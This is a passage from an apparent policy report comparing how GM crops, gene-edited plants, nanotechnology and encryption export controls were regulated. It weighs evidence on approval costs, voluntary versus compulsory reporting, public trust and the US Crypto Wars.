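| Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, 2007 | About $6 million to $15 million for maize, across the main growing and importing countries | University economists, partly from company data |
| Phillips McDougall, 2011 | $35 million, out of $136 million for the whole development | Consultants paid by the six largest companies |
| AgbioInvestor, 2022 | $43 million, out of $115 million for the whole development | Consultants paid by CropLife International, the industry's trade body |

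Companies benefit from high estimates of approval costs when they lobby for lighter rules, and outsiders can't check the industry surveys because firms keep the underlying costs secret. Phillips and Williams found estimates as low as $73,000 for one trait in one country. Much of the difference between estimates comes from what each study counts, since the industry figure covers approval to grow a crop in two countries and sell it in five more. Even within the economists' range, a company could easily recover the cost from a popular maize trait, but most university laboratories couldn't afford it.

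According to Phillips and Williams, the secrecy exists because companies regard their skill at getting approval as a valuable asset that competitors might copy, which is evidence of entrenchment. An article on the pro-biotechnology site AgBioWorld says that the big companies' own regulatory departments do almost all the work for commercial releases. Experience matters because the requirements are vague, and a newcomer is likely to be worse at guessing what will satisfy regulators. ISAAA's *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007), a summary by a group that promotes GM crops, attributes part of the variation in costs to developers' differing guesses about how many trials and tests regulators would require.

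A crop also needs approval in the countries that import it. If an exporting country approves a crop before its customers do, importers may reject whole shipments that contain traces of it. ITIF (2016), a think tank that favours innovation, calls these "asynchronous approvals" and blames them for a series of trade disruptions. In late 2013, for example, China began rejecting American maize that contained a Syngenta trait it had not approved. American farmers sued Syngenta over the fall in prices, and in 2017 the company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, which a small firm could not have survived.

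Delay adds to the cost. Phillips McDougall found that the regulatory stage took under four years for traits launched before 2002 and five and a half years by 2011. CropLife Australia (2011) said the growing burden was hurting public institutions and smaller companies. Its members were the large companies, so it was not defending them when it described the harm to smaller ones, but they also wanted the same rules relaxed.

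### Seed companies, patents and shoppers

Economists at USDA calculated that the four largest seed companies made 21 percent of the world's seed sales in 1994 and 54 percent in 2009. Between 2018 and 2020, two companies, Bayer (which had bought Monsanto) and Corteva (formed from a merger of Dow and DuPont), supplied the seed for about 72 percent of American maize acres and 66 percent of soybean acres.

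Large companies began buying seed firms to get the best varieties to carry their new genes, not because of approval costs. Monsanto bought Asgrow, Holden's and DeKalb in 1997 and 1998, and DuPont completed its purchase of Pioneer in 1999. American approval was quick then, and APHIS had cleared Monsanto's first weedkiller-tolerant soybean in about eight months. Patents made the new genes worth owning. The US Supreme Court had allowed patents on living organisms in 1980, and the Patent Office extended them to plants in 1985. Large companies also bought up vegetable seed firms, although very few GM vegetables have ever reached the market. Monsanto became the leader in vegetable seed in 2005 by buying Seminis.

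Once the industry was concentrated, approval costs probably helped keep it that way. Subramaniam and Reed, who reviewed 25 years of American approvals, attribute the concentration to the combined rise in the costs and risks of developing, deregulating and marketing a product. Approval rules can also extend a company's control over a trait after its patent expires. When Monsanto's patent on the soybean trait expired in 2015, any breeder could use the gene, but exports still depended on foreign approvals that someone had to keep renewing. Monsanto promised to maintain them until 2021.

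Several GM crops failed because buyers rejected them or growers feared they would. Monsanto stopped selling an insect-resistant potato in 2001 after fast-food chains and processors refused it, and dropped a GM wheat in 2004 because farmers feared losing export customers. Both are major crops, and Monsanto could afford the approvals. The University of Saskatchewan, a public institution, developed a GM flax that passed Canadian review in the 1990s. Flax growers had it withdrawn from sale in 2001, before it was widely planted, because Europe bought most of their crop. In 2009, traces of it were found in shipments to Europe, and flax exports there stopped.

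Approval costs explain fairly well why companies and universities left minor crops alone, but they explain much less about who owns the seed business. Jamie Miller and Kent Bradford reported in 2010 that scientists had published hundreds of studies on GM fruit, vegetables, nuts and other speciality crops, but almost none of these crops had reached farmers. Hawaii's virus-resistant papaya is a well-known exception. Public scientists got it through American approval by 1998, while growers were losing their orchards to the virus and were desperate for it.

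### The case for strict rules

Unlike a dangerous laboratory culture, which can be destroyed, pollen from a GM crop cannot be recalled once it spreads. In 2003 Scotts and Monsanto tested a weedkiller-tolerant golf-course grass in Oregon. EPA scientists found that its pollen had fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away, and the grass still grows wild in parts of the state. In 2000 campaigners found that taco shells contained a GM maize the EPA had approved only for animal feed. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice got into the American rice supply, which shut American rice out of foreign markets. Bayer, which owned the GM rice, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million.

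Investigators confirmed no illness from any of these cases, and in 2016 the National Academies committee found no evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The escapes hurt farmers' sales and, in Oregon, left people having to control the grass. All three happened under American rules, which suggests that those rules were weak at containing field trials and keeping crops separate, a problem that more tests in the approval dossier would not have fixed.

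The other argument for strict rules is that they build public trust. Britons bought a clearly labelled GM tomato paste in large quantities from 1996, and sales collapsed only when a public scare began in 1998. Monsanto's executives had been right that acceptance depended on reassurance. But Europe's strict rules did not restore acceptance after 2004, and most European farmers and shops still avoid GM crops. Strict rules may be necessary for public trust, but the European record suggests they are not enough. The dispute led officials to try to avoid a similar one over nanotechnology.

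Exporters have a more practical reason for wanting rules, since foreign buyers may stop accepting American grain if nobody in the United States has checked it. The Weed Science Society of America's *USDA-2026-0133, Request for information on Modified Organisms* (2026), a comment on its website, urges APHIS to keep its risk-based oversight because trade, public health and public trust depend on it.

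### Gene-edited plants in 2026

In 2020 USDA replaced its plant-pest test with a rule based on a plant's properties, and exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could have made. Farm and environmental groups sued. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rule and restored the older ones, finding that USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) had broken the law on how agencies make rules. Developers of gene-edited plants can again ask APHIS whether it regulates their plants, according to Morrison Foerster's *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms*.

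In May 2026 USDA asked the public how to replace the rules again. It said decades of reviews had found no distinct pest risks from engineered plants, and asked whether the old and new rules had disproportionately burdened small developers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the department planned an interim rule for 2026.

Small projects do get through the old rules, but slowly. On 28 August 2026, APHIS deregulated a genetically engineered American chestnut (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). A fungus killed billions of American chestnuts in the twentieth century. Scientists at a New York state college had added a wheat gene that helps the tree survive the fungus, and had filed their petition in January 2020. In October, APHIS also deregulated a flower company's red marigold (ISAAA, 2026,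 *USDA APHIS Deregulates Genetically Engineered Marigold With Red Flowers*).

The EU changed its law on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the new regulation, which divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the plants are exempt from most GM rules, though seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use the plants. Category 2 plants still need full approval, and member countries may ban their cultivation. The rules apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and until then gene-edited plants count as GM.

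The European law also excludes from category 1 any edited plant that tolerates a weedkiller or produces a known insecticide, however small the change. European farmers can still plant weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape that breeders created through chemical mutation, because the old exemption still applies.

Supporters expect the reform to let smaller breeders in. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, who favour gene editing, say in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026) that the old rules often cost developers tens of millions of euros and so limited the market to large multinationals. But their figures show that six major crops account for more than two thirds of gene-editing studies worldwide, including in countries with lighter rules, so cheaper approval may not bring many more minor crops. Opponents worry about patents, which companies can still obtain on edited plants.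 To address this, the regulation provides for a voluntary code of conduct on licensing, a duty to declare relevant patents, and a study of their effects. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

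## Nanotechnology: a long debate about risk and few rules

After Europe's dispute over GM crops, officials in Britain and the United States wanted nanotechnology to have an easier reception. They commissioned studies, consulted the public and asked companies to volunteer information about their products. Binding rules came late and were mostly modest, so this case is mainly about what a long debate can achieve without them.

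### Two meanings of one word

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it to mean hypothetical machines, which he called molecular assemblers, that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build copies of itself, and Drexler warned that such copies might spread out of control and consume the living world. People nicknamed this scenario "grey goo".

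Industry used the word "nanotechnology" for particles, fibres and coatings with at least one dimension below about 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide. By 2003 companies were selling such materials in sunscreens, scratch-resistant lenses and stain-resistant trousers. Small particles behave differently from large ones partly because a larger share of their material lies at the surface. Cutting a one-centimetre cube into cubes ten nanometres wide increases its total surface area from 6 square centimetres to 600 square metres. This makes many materials more reactive, which is useful in catalysts but may harm the lungs if people inhale the particles.

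Chemical law mostly did not distinguish substances by particle size. American companies have to notify the EPA before they make a new chemical, but whether a chemical is new depends on its molecular identity. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), particles of one form of titanium dioxide count as the same chemical whether they are 10 or 20 nanometres wide. A company could therefore start selling a finer grade of an old powder without telling the agency. Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, counted as new. The EPA had received more than fifty notices for nanotubes and other new nanomaterials since January 2005.

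### The argument over self-copying machines

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought Drexler's warning to a wide audience in an April 2000 essay in *Wired*. He argued that nanomachines, robots and engineered organisms were all dangerous because they could copy themselves, and that scientists should give up some lines of research. In 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, about an escaped swarm of nanomachines.

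Drexler's best-known scientific critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the four letters in which they argued to readers of a chemists' magazine.

Smalley had argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom involved, but its "fingers" would be made of atoms and so would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be sticky, since an atom might stay attached to a finger. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes do, and each atom's bonds to its neighbours would keep it in place.

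Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, writing that they work only in water and that living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, because their atoms have to move along a particular path and only something much like an enzyme can guide them. He expected the reliable reactions to form "a very, very short list".

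Drexler was right that Smalley had attacked a design Drexler had not proposed. But when Smalley asked for the chemistry, Drexler could offer only theory and computer modelling, and he did not show that the list would be long.

Smalley also feared that talk of nanobots would cost the field public support, and he ended their exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children". Drexler thought that false reassurance would cause a worse backlash later. Neither wanted restrictions, and Drexler argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous American research more urgent.

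The letters appeared on 1 December 2003. Two days later President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine about technology and society, claimed that lawmakers who discussed the field's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's machines, not "stain-free nano-pants". If so, speculation helped raise money for ordinary materials science. Congress asked the National Research Council to study molecular manufacturing, and in 2006 the council's committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could do.

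### Campaigners, officials and the 2004 report

The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had fought GM crops, took up nanotechnology in 2002 and called for an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, labelled the news "ban-it-first-ask-questions-later" in its notice *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) brought the demand to a wider audience.

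ETC Group's case concerned products already on sale. According to its *Size Matters!* (2003), parents were putting sunscreen containing nanoparticles on infants, and regulators did not test a nanoscale substance if they had approved it in a coarser form. Two recent studies had also found that nanotubes could damage the lungs of mice.

Some of the replies concerned Drexler's machines instead. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology objected that a global shutdown of molecular nanotechnology would drive research underground and create a black market, according to a notice on the website Nanotechnology Now. That would be a real worry with a powerful technology that is easy to hide, but much less so with sunscreen ingredients, which are worth making only if companies can sell them openly.

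In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, though he later said he had never used the phrase. Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, said nanotechnology must not become a media scare to rival the one over GM crops. In the speech *New Technologies*, Moore (2003), an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, explained why officials were nervous. She said shoppers had seen no benefit from GM food and could not avoid it, while British scientists had mostly stayed out of the argument or called the public ignorant. She advised companies to sell the "cool" and life-saving products first, and to label them. To show how vulnerable the industry was, she imagined an election-year campaign asking mothers whether sunscreen was protecting their children or endangering them.

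Moore also reported that over half of Europeans and about a third of Americans answered "don't know" when pollsters asked whether nanotechnology would improve the future. That was a reason to consult people early, before opinions hardened, but Collingridge's dilemma applied to the public as well as to officials, because people could say little about products they had never heard of. In 2005 a British "nanojury" of about twenty people from West Yorkshire heard from experts over several weeks and asked for plain labels and more openness about public spending, but nobody has shown that their advice changed a policy.

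The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study, which they published on 29 July 2004. The working group found no evidence that anyone was close to building self-copying machines. It concentrated on free particles, which people can breathe in, rather than particles fixed inside a solid such as a tennis racket. The Royal Society's official page for the report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), describes nanoparticles as "one small area" of the field.

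The group rejected a moratorium but wanted regulators to treat a familiar chemical as a new substance when companies made it as nanoparticles. It also recommended that an expert committee approve nanoparticles before companies put them in cosmetics, that ingredient lists name them, and that factories handle them as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. It asked for a research centre on the hazards, costing £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years, but ministers declined to create one. In 2007 the government's science advisers found that the government had spent about £600,000 a year on research into the health and environmental effects.

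### The voluntary reporting schemes

In September 2006, Britain began a two-year voluntary reporting scheme to gather evidence for judging the risks of nanotechnology and deciding whether existing rules covered them. The environment department, Defra, had said in its consultation findings that there was very little such evidence. The Royal Society and its partner academy supported the scheme on condition that it did not delay research into hazards.

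The UK's voluntary reporting scheme had received six submissions by April 2007, two of them from universities. Defra said it believed more were on the way (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Thirteen months later the total was nine, with none in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*).

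The EPA opened a larger programme in January 2008. The basic part asked companies for information they already had, and the in-depth part asked them to pay for new tests. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. By 8 December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in testing.

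EPA staff compared these reports with two public lists of nanomaterials and products and estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the different nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The estimate is rough, because the lists included foreign suppliers, products outside the law's scope and unverified claims by manufacturers. The contents of the submissions are better evidence of failure. Most described the material and its uses, but very few included the studies regulators most needed, on toxicity and on what happened to the material in the environment. The EPA still called the programme successful at its halfway point, partly because it had identified several companies that should have filed compulsory notices for nanotubes and similar materials.

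Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, wrote that a diverse group of stakeholders had urged the EPA more than three years earlier to develop compulsory reporting rules alongside the voluntary scheme and to end the scheme's basic part within six months. The EPA did neither. It completed a compulsory reporting rule in 2017, nine years after the scheme began. The voluntary scheme may have delayed that rule by giving officials a reason to wait, but the slow federal rule-making process could explain much of the delay.

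Voluntary schemes can work when companies gain by joining. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that every company that brought a GM food to the American market went through the FDA's voluntary safety consultation. Skipping it risked losing buyers' trust. Nanomaterials companies, however, gained little from telling the EPA about their products, and risked prompting awkward questions or revealing something useful to competitors.

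### The rules that did arrive

Berkeley, California, passed what was probably the first law specifically about nanomaterials in December 2006. The city required businesses that made or used manufactured nanoparticles to disclose what they knew about the particles' toxicity and explain how they would handle and contain them. The most obvious targets, the University of California and the nearby federal laboratory, were outside the city's authority. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had regulated recombinant DNA thirty years earlier, considered a similar law. In 2008 its health department advised against one and instead proposed a voluntary survey and help for small laboratories.

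The EU first wrote nanomaterials into law in its cosmetics regulation of November 2009. Since 2013, companies have had to put "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanomaterial ingredient, and a 2011 food labelling law contains a similar rule. Both laws require a definition of nanomaterials, which the EU struggled to find. In 2011 the European Commission recommended counting a material as nano if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

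Because the definition counts particles instead of weighing them, a powder qualifies as nano if 60 percent of its particles are round and 50 nanometres wide and the rest are round and 500 nanometres wide, even though the smaller ones make up only about 0.15 percent of its weight. Companies had sold many such powders for decades as pigments and fillers. A definition based on size is easy to state, but it is a poor guide to danger because it covers harmless materials and does not account for shape.

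France has the clearest test of compulsory reporting. Since 2013, it has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanoscale substance a year to declare it.

| Scheme | Duty to report | What companies sent |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, from 2006 | None | 11 submissions by late 2008, including 2 from universities |
| United States, from 2008 | None | Reports from 29 companies and associations by December 2008 |
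| France, from 2013 | Yes, above 100 grams a year | Over 3,000 declarations in the first year, covering about 500,000 tonnes |

The French and British economies are of similar size, so the gap is strong evidence that the legal duty mattered. But the gap exaggerates the effect, because the French rules also cover distributors and long-established materials such as carbon black, the powder that strengthens tyres. Even with the legal duty, the French health agency reported in 2020 that much of the data was missing or unusable.

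### A false alarm, a real hazard and public opinion

In March 2006 about a hundred Germans reported breathing trouble after using a bathroom and glass sealant called Magic Nano, and six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. Shops withdrew the spray within days, and the ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium. Two months later Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment announced that the product contained no nanoparticles; its name referred to the thin film it left behind. Officials dealt with the injuries under ordinary product safety law, and no dispute like the one over GM crops followed.

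In May 2008, Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues published evidence of a real hazard from a study of mice. They tested whether carbon nanotubes might act like asbestos, whose long fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen. Immune cells cannot fully swallow fibres that are too long, and their failed attempts cause lasting inflammation. The researchers injected mice with long nanotubes, short or tangled ones, asbestos fibres, or ordinary carbon particles. Within a week, the long nanotubes caused inflammation and scar-like lumps similar to those from long asbestos fibres, while the short and tangled ones caused little of either.

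The scientists injected the nanotubes directly into the abdomen, so the experiment did not show that people would inhale enough of them to be harmed. It was also too short for cancer to develop. But it suggested which shape to avoid, and that was more useful to manufacturers than a general warning about nanomaterials.

Officials had hoped that information would make the public more confident. Dan Kahan of Yale and colleagues tested this in 2009 on about 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology. Some read only a brief description, while others also read balanced paragraphs on its possible risks and benefits. Among those who read only the description, around 61 percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks, whether they valued free enterprise and established authority or held egalitarian and communal values. Among those who also read the paragraphs, the estimated shares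 were 86 percent of the free-enterprise group and 23 percent of the egalitarian group.

Balanced information polarised people who had previously agreed. But the experiment measured their immediate reaction to a few sentences, and nanotechnology never became a partisan issue in the United States, perhaps because few people heard enough about it to take sides. The result weakens the case for consulting the public to win support, but not for consulting it to find out what people want.

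### Did the debate crowd out safety work or chill investment?

Smalley and many others worried that grey goo distracted people from real hazards. Grey goo did make headlines, but the campaigners whom officials most feared paid it little attention. The ETC Group pointed out that only four of the 80 pages of *The Big Down* discussed molecular manufacturing, and it later called grey goo a "red herring", according to Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks*. In Britain, the prince's reported fears also led to the 2004 study, which drew attention to the more ordinary hazards of nanoparticles.

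Spending on safety research was low at first, but there is no sign that money went to grey goo instead. The US government's nanotechnology programme spent about $35 million on health and environmental research in 2005 (3 percent of its budget) and about $90 million in 2010 (5 percent). A simpler explanation for Britain's neglect is that ministers refused to fund the centre their advisers had requested. Nobody can show what either government would have spent if Drexler had never written his book.

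The claim that the debate frightened off investors has even less support. Annual US government spending on nanotechnology grew from under $500 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010, and Marchant and colleagues put the total by 2024 at over $43 billion. A public inventory of consumer products that their makers described as nanotechnology grew from 54 in 2005 to more than 1,800 in 2015. The inventory is a poor count of what companies sold, because they choose whether to advertise the term, but it does not suggest that they were hiding their use of nanotechnology from the public.

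Some European food and cosmetics companies may have dropped nanoscale ingredients to avoid the label. Nobody has measured how many did, or whether shoppers lost anything as a result. The industry as a whole may have been affected too slightly to show in these figures, but a large effect is unlikely.

### What is known about the harms

Marchant and colleagues conclude that both the risks and the promises were exaggerated. They find no evidence of a new wave of disease among people who make nanomaterials. They name COVID-19 vaccines, which use particles of fat to carry genetic instructions into cells, as the clearest medical success.

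A few reports suggest harm at work. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven women who fell ill, two of them fatally, after spraying a paste containing nanoparticles in a poorly ventilated room. Fumes from heated plastic could also have caused the illness. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of long, rigid nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on animal studies, and found too little evidence to classify the others. By then the main American workplace research agency had recommended a very low exposure limit for all nanotubes.

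Titanium dioxide, a white colouring in sweets and chewing gum, is the most widely eaten nanomaterial. It contains many particles under 100 nanometres, but it had been in food for decades before anyone called it a nanomaterial. In 2021 the EU's food safety agency said it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned it from food the next year. Regulators elsewhere, including Britain's, judged the same evidence less worrying and still allow it.

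The lack of illness among nanotube workers is reassuring about fast-acting effects but is weaker evidence about cancer. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in asbestos. If long nanotubes had the same effect, most cases from early-2000s factories would not have appeared yet.

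## US export controls on encryption, 1976 to 2000, compared with controls on hardware

The American government began with strict export controls on encryption and spent years relaxing them, whereas officials who worried about nanotechnology mostly asked companies for information. An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. Until the 1990s, a company exporting a product that kept messages secret needed the same kind of licence as a company exporting tanks. Americans could use any encryption at home, but the export rules affected what companies offered them. Software features dating from those rules were still exposing websites to attack in 2015.

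### Keys and the time needed to guess them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, stored as a string of bits (0s and 1s). The scrambling method is often public, so secrecy depends on the key. If the method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until one makes the text readable.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try them all in 1.1 million seconds, or about 13 days, and on average finds the right one halfway through. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so trying every key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long.

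| Key length | Possible keys | Time at a million keys a second | Time at a billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | Nearly 2,300 years | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years | About 10^22 years |

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, as it roughly did in the 1980s and 1990s, computers become about a thousand times faster in 15 years. A 40-bit key that takes 13 days to break when officials set the limit would take 18 minutes by then. To keep the protection constant, officials would have to raise the limit by one bit every 18 months.

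According to *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning, 1997), a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with 120 workstations and a few supercomputers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours with 250 computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

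Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, lets two computers agree on a secret key without an eavesdropper learning it, even if the computers have had no previous contact. It relies on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Shortcuts exist for these problems, so public keys have to be much longer than secret ones, and a 512-bit public key is weak.

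### Why encryption counted as a weapon

For decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption were armed forces and governments, so American officials put all of it on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of export-controlled military goods. Businesses began to need encryption in the 1970s, when computers started exchanging valuable data. In 1977 the government adopted a cipher from IBM, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), to protect its own unclassified information. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, but the company reportedly shortened it to 56 bits after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Diffie and Hellman objected that 56 bits were too few and predicted that by 1994 someone could build a machine that found keys for $100 each.

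The NSA first wanted to control cryptography research. It hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing, but the committee suggested only that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) argues that the government then turned to export rules because it could control what companies sold but not what professors published.

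Products on the Munitions List were much harder to sell abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) compares the State Department's rules for these products with the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers abroad could get an equivalent product elsewhere. The State Department had no deadline, could ignore foreign availability and did not have to defend its decisions in court. In *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, Altman and McGlone, two lawyers who advised exporters, say that the State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which encryption products needed a licence.

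Officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength, as they might separate guns by calibre. This did not work well, because a bank moving a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as an army's.

The National Research Council found that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government learn about new products and influence them, since companies had to explain their products before exporting them. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually reduce what they could overhear, so they wanted to gain time.

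### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government agreed on an easier export procedure with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group. Mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's list if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of no more than 40 bits. The public keys that protected those secret keys could have no more than 512 bits. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment. Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get licences for stronger products.

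Both ciphers belonged to RSA Data Security, a California company, and other firms had to pay to use them. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who sued over the controls, wrote on his cr.yp.to blog in 2024 that the NSA was presumably happy to strengthen the market position of ciphers it could break. This was a mild form of entrenchment, since RSA was already a leading supplier.

The 40-bit limit satisfied neither side. Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month, so the encryption was no use to a company protecting its personnel records. But interception systems have a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and widespread use of even weak encryption would have made that much harder.

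The limit also reduced security inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half of their sales abroad, so they designed products they could export. Keeping a stronger version for Americans was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Some companies did so anyway, including Netscape, which made the leading web browser and offered 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Both versions had to work with the same websites, so the software let a browser and a website agree on a method both could use. According to Bernstein, 95 percent of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s relied on 512-bit public keys.

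### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. New America, a Washington think tank, dates the "Crypto Wars" from this proposal. The chip used 80-bit keys and a secret cipher that the NSA had designed. Each chip had a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted with its permanent key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the permanent key, recover the key for the call and listen.

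In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the Clipper chip to make calls that even the government could not decrypt. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to test whether the part of the signal meant for the police was genuine. A caller could generate random values for that part until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, or less than an hour.

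The government adopted the chip as a standard, but few people bought it. Companies had little reason to choose a telephone whose keys the American government held, foreign customers had even less, and criminals could use other encryption. Officials kept the idea of government access to keys, which they now called key recovery, and offered easier export terms to companies that built it into their products.

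### PGP and the court cases

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with 128-bit keys. It was soon available on computers outside the United States, and a federal grand jury investigated whether Zimmermann had broken the export law. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation. Diffie and Landau suggest that the book helps explain the decision, because the government would have had to argue that the First Amendment did not cover a printed book.

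In 1994 the State Department ruled that anyone could export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He challenged the rules in court in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled, two to one, that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

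Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In 1998 a trial judge ruled against him, holding that such code was mainly a tool rather than speech. In April 2000 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back for the judge to reconsider under the new export rules. Neither case ended with a final judgment against the controls, but the government risked losing in court if it kept them.

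### How the limits rose

In May 1996 a National Research Council committee warned that the policy had to change. A former deputy secretary of state led the 16-member committee, which included people from law, intelligence and computer science. It concluded that widespread private use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run" and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. The committee recommended allowing exports of 56-bit DES and relaxing the controls gradually, without abolishing them. It also advised the government not to push key recovery before anyone had experience with it.

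In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Its officials still did not have to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and the Justice Department gained a vote on export licences. *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 summary by the Congressional Research Service, lists the stages that followed.

| Date | What companies could export |
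|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit mass-market software |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, for two years, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise, after one review |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one review, except to seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism |

Officials announced the unconditional 56-bit limit in September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key. The limit was sensible when the committee recommended it in 1996, but it was too weak to protect anything valuable by the time the government adopted it.

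### Foreign rivals and lost sales

American companies complained that the controls sent business to foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used ciphers stronger than DES. Foreign products were on average as good as American ones, and some foreign firms warned on their websites that American products came with red tape and weak encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the study, and one of the lead researchers worked for an American security software company.

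The count shows that strong encryption was available abroad, so refusing an American company a licence did not keep a determined buyer from getting it. It is weaker evidence of lost sales, because it counted every product equally, however few copies it sold. Earlier editions of the survey also weaken the claim of lost sales. The American share of listed products was 59 percent both in December 1996, with 823 American products and 570 foreign ones, and a year later, with 963 and 656.

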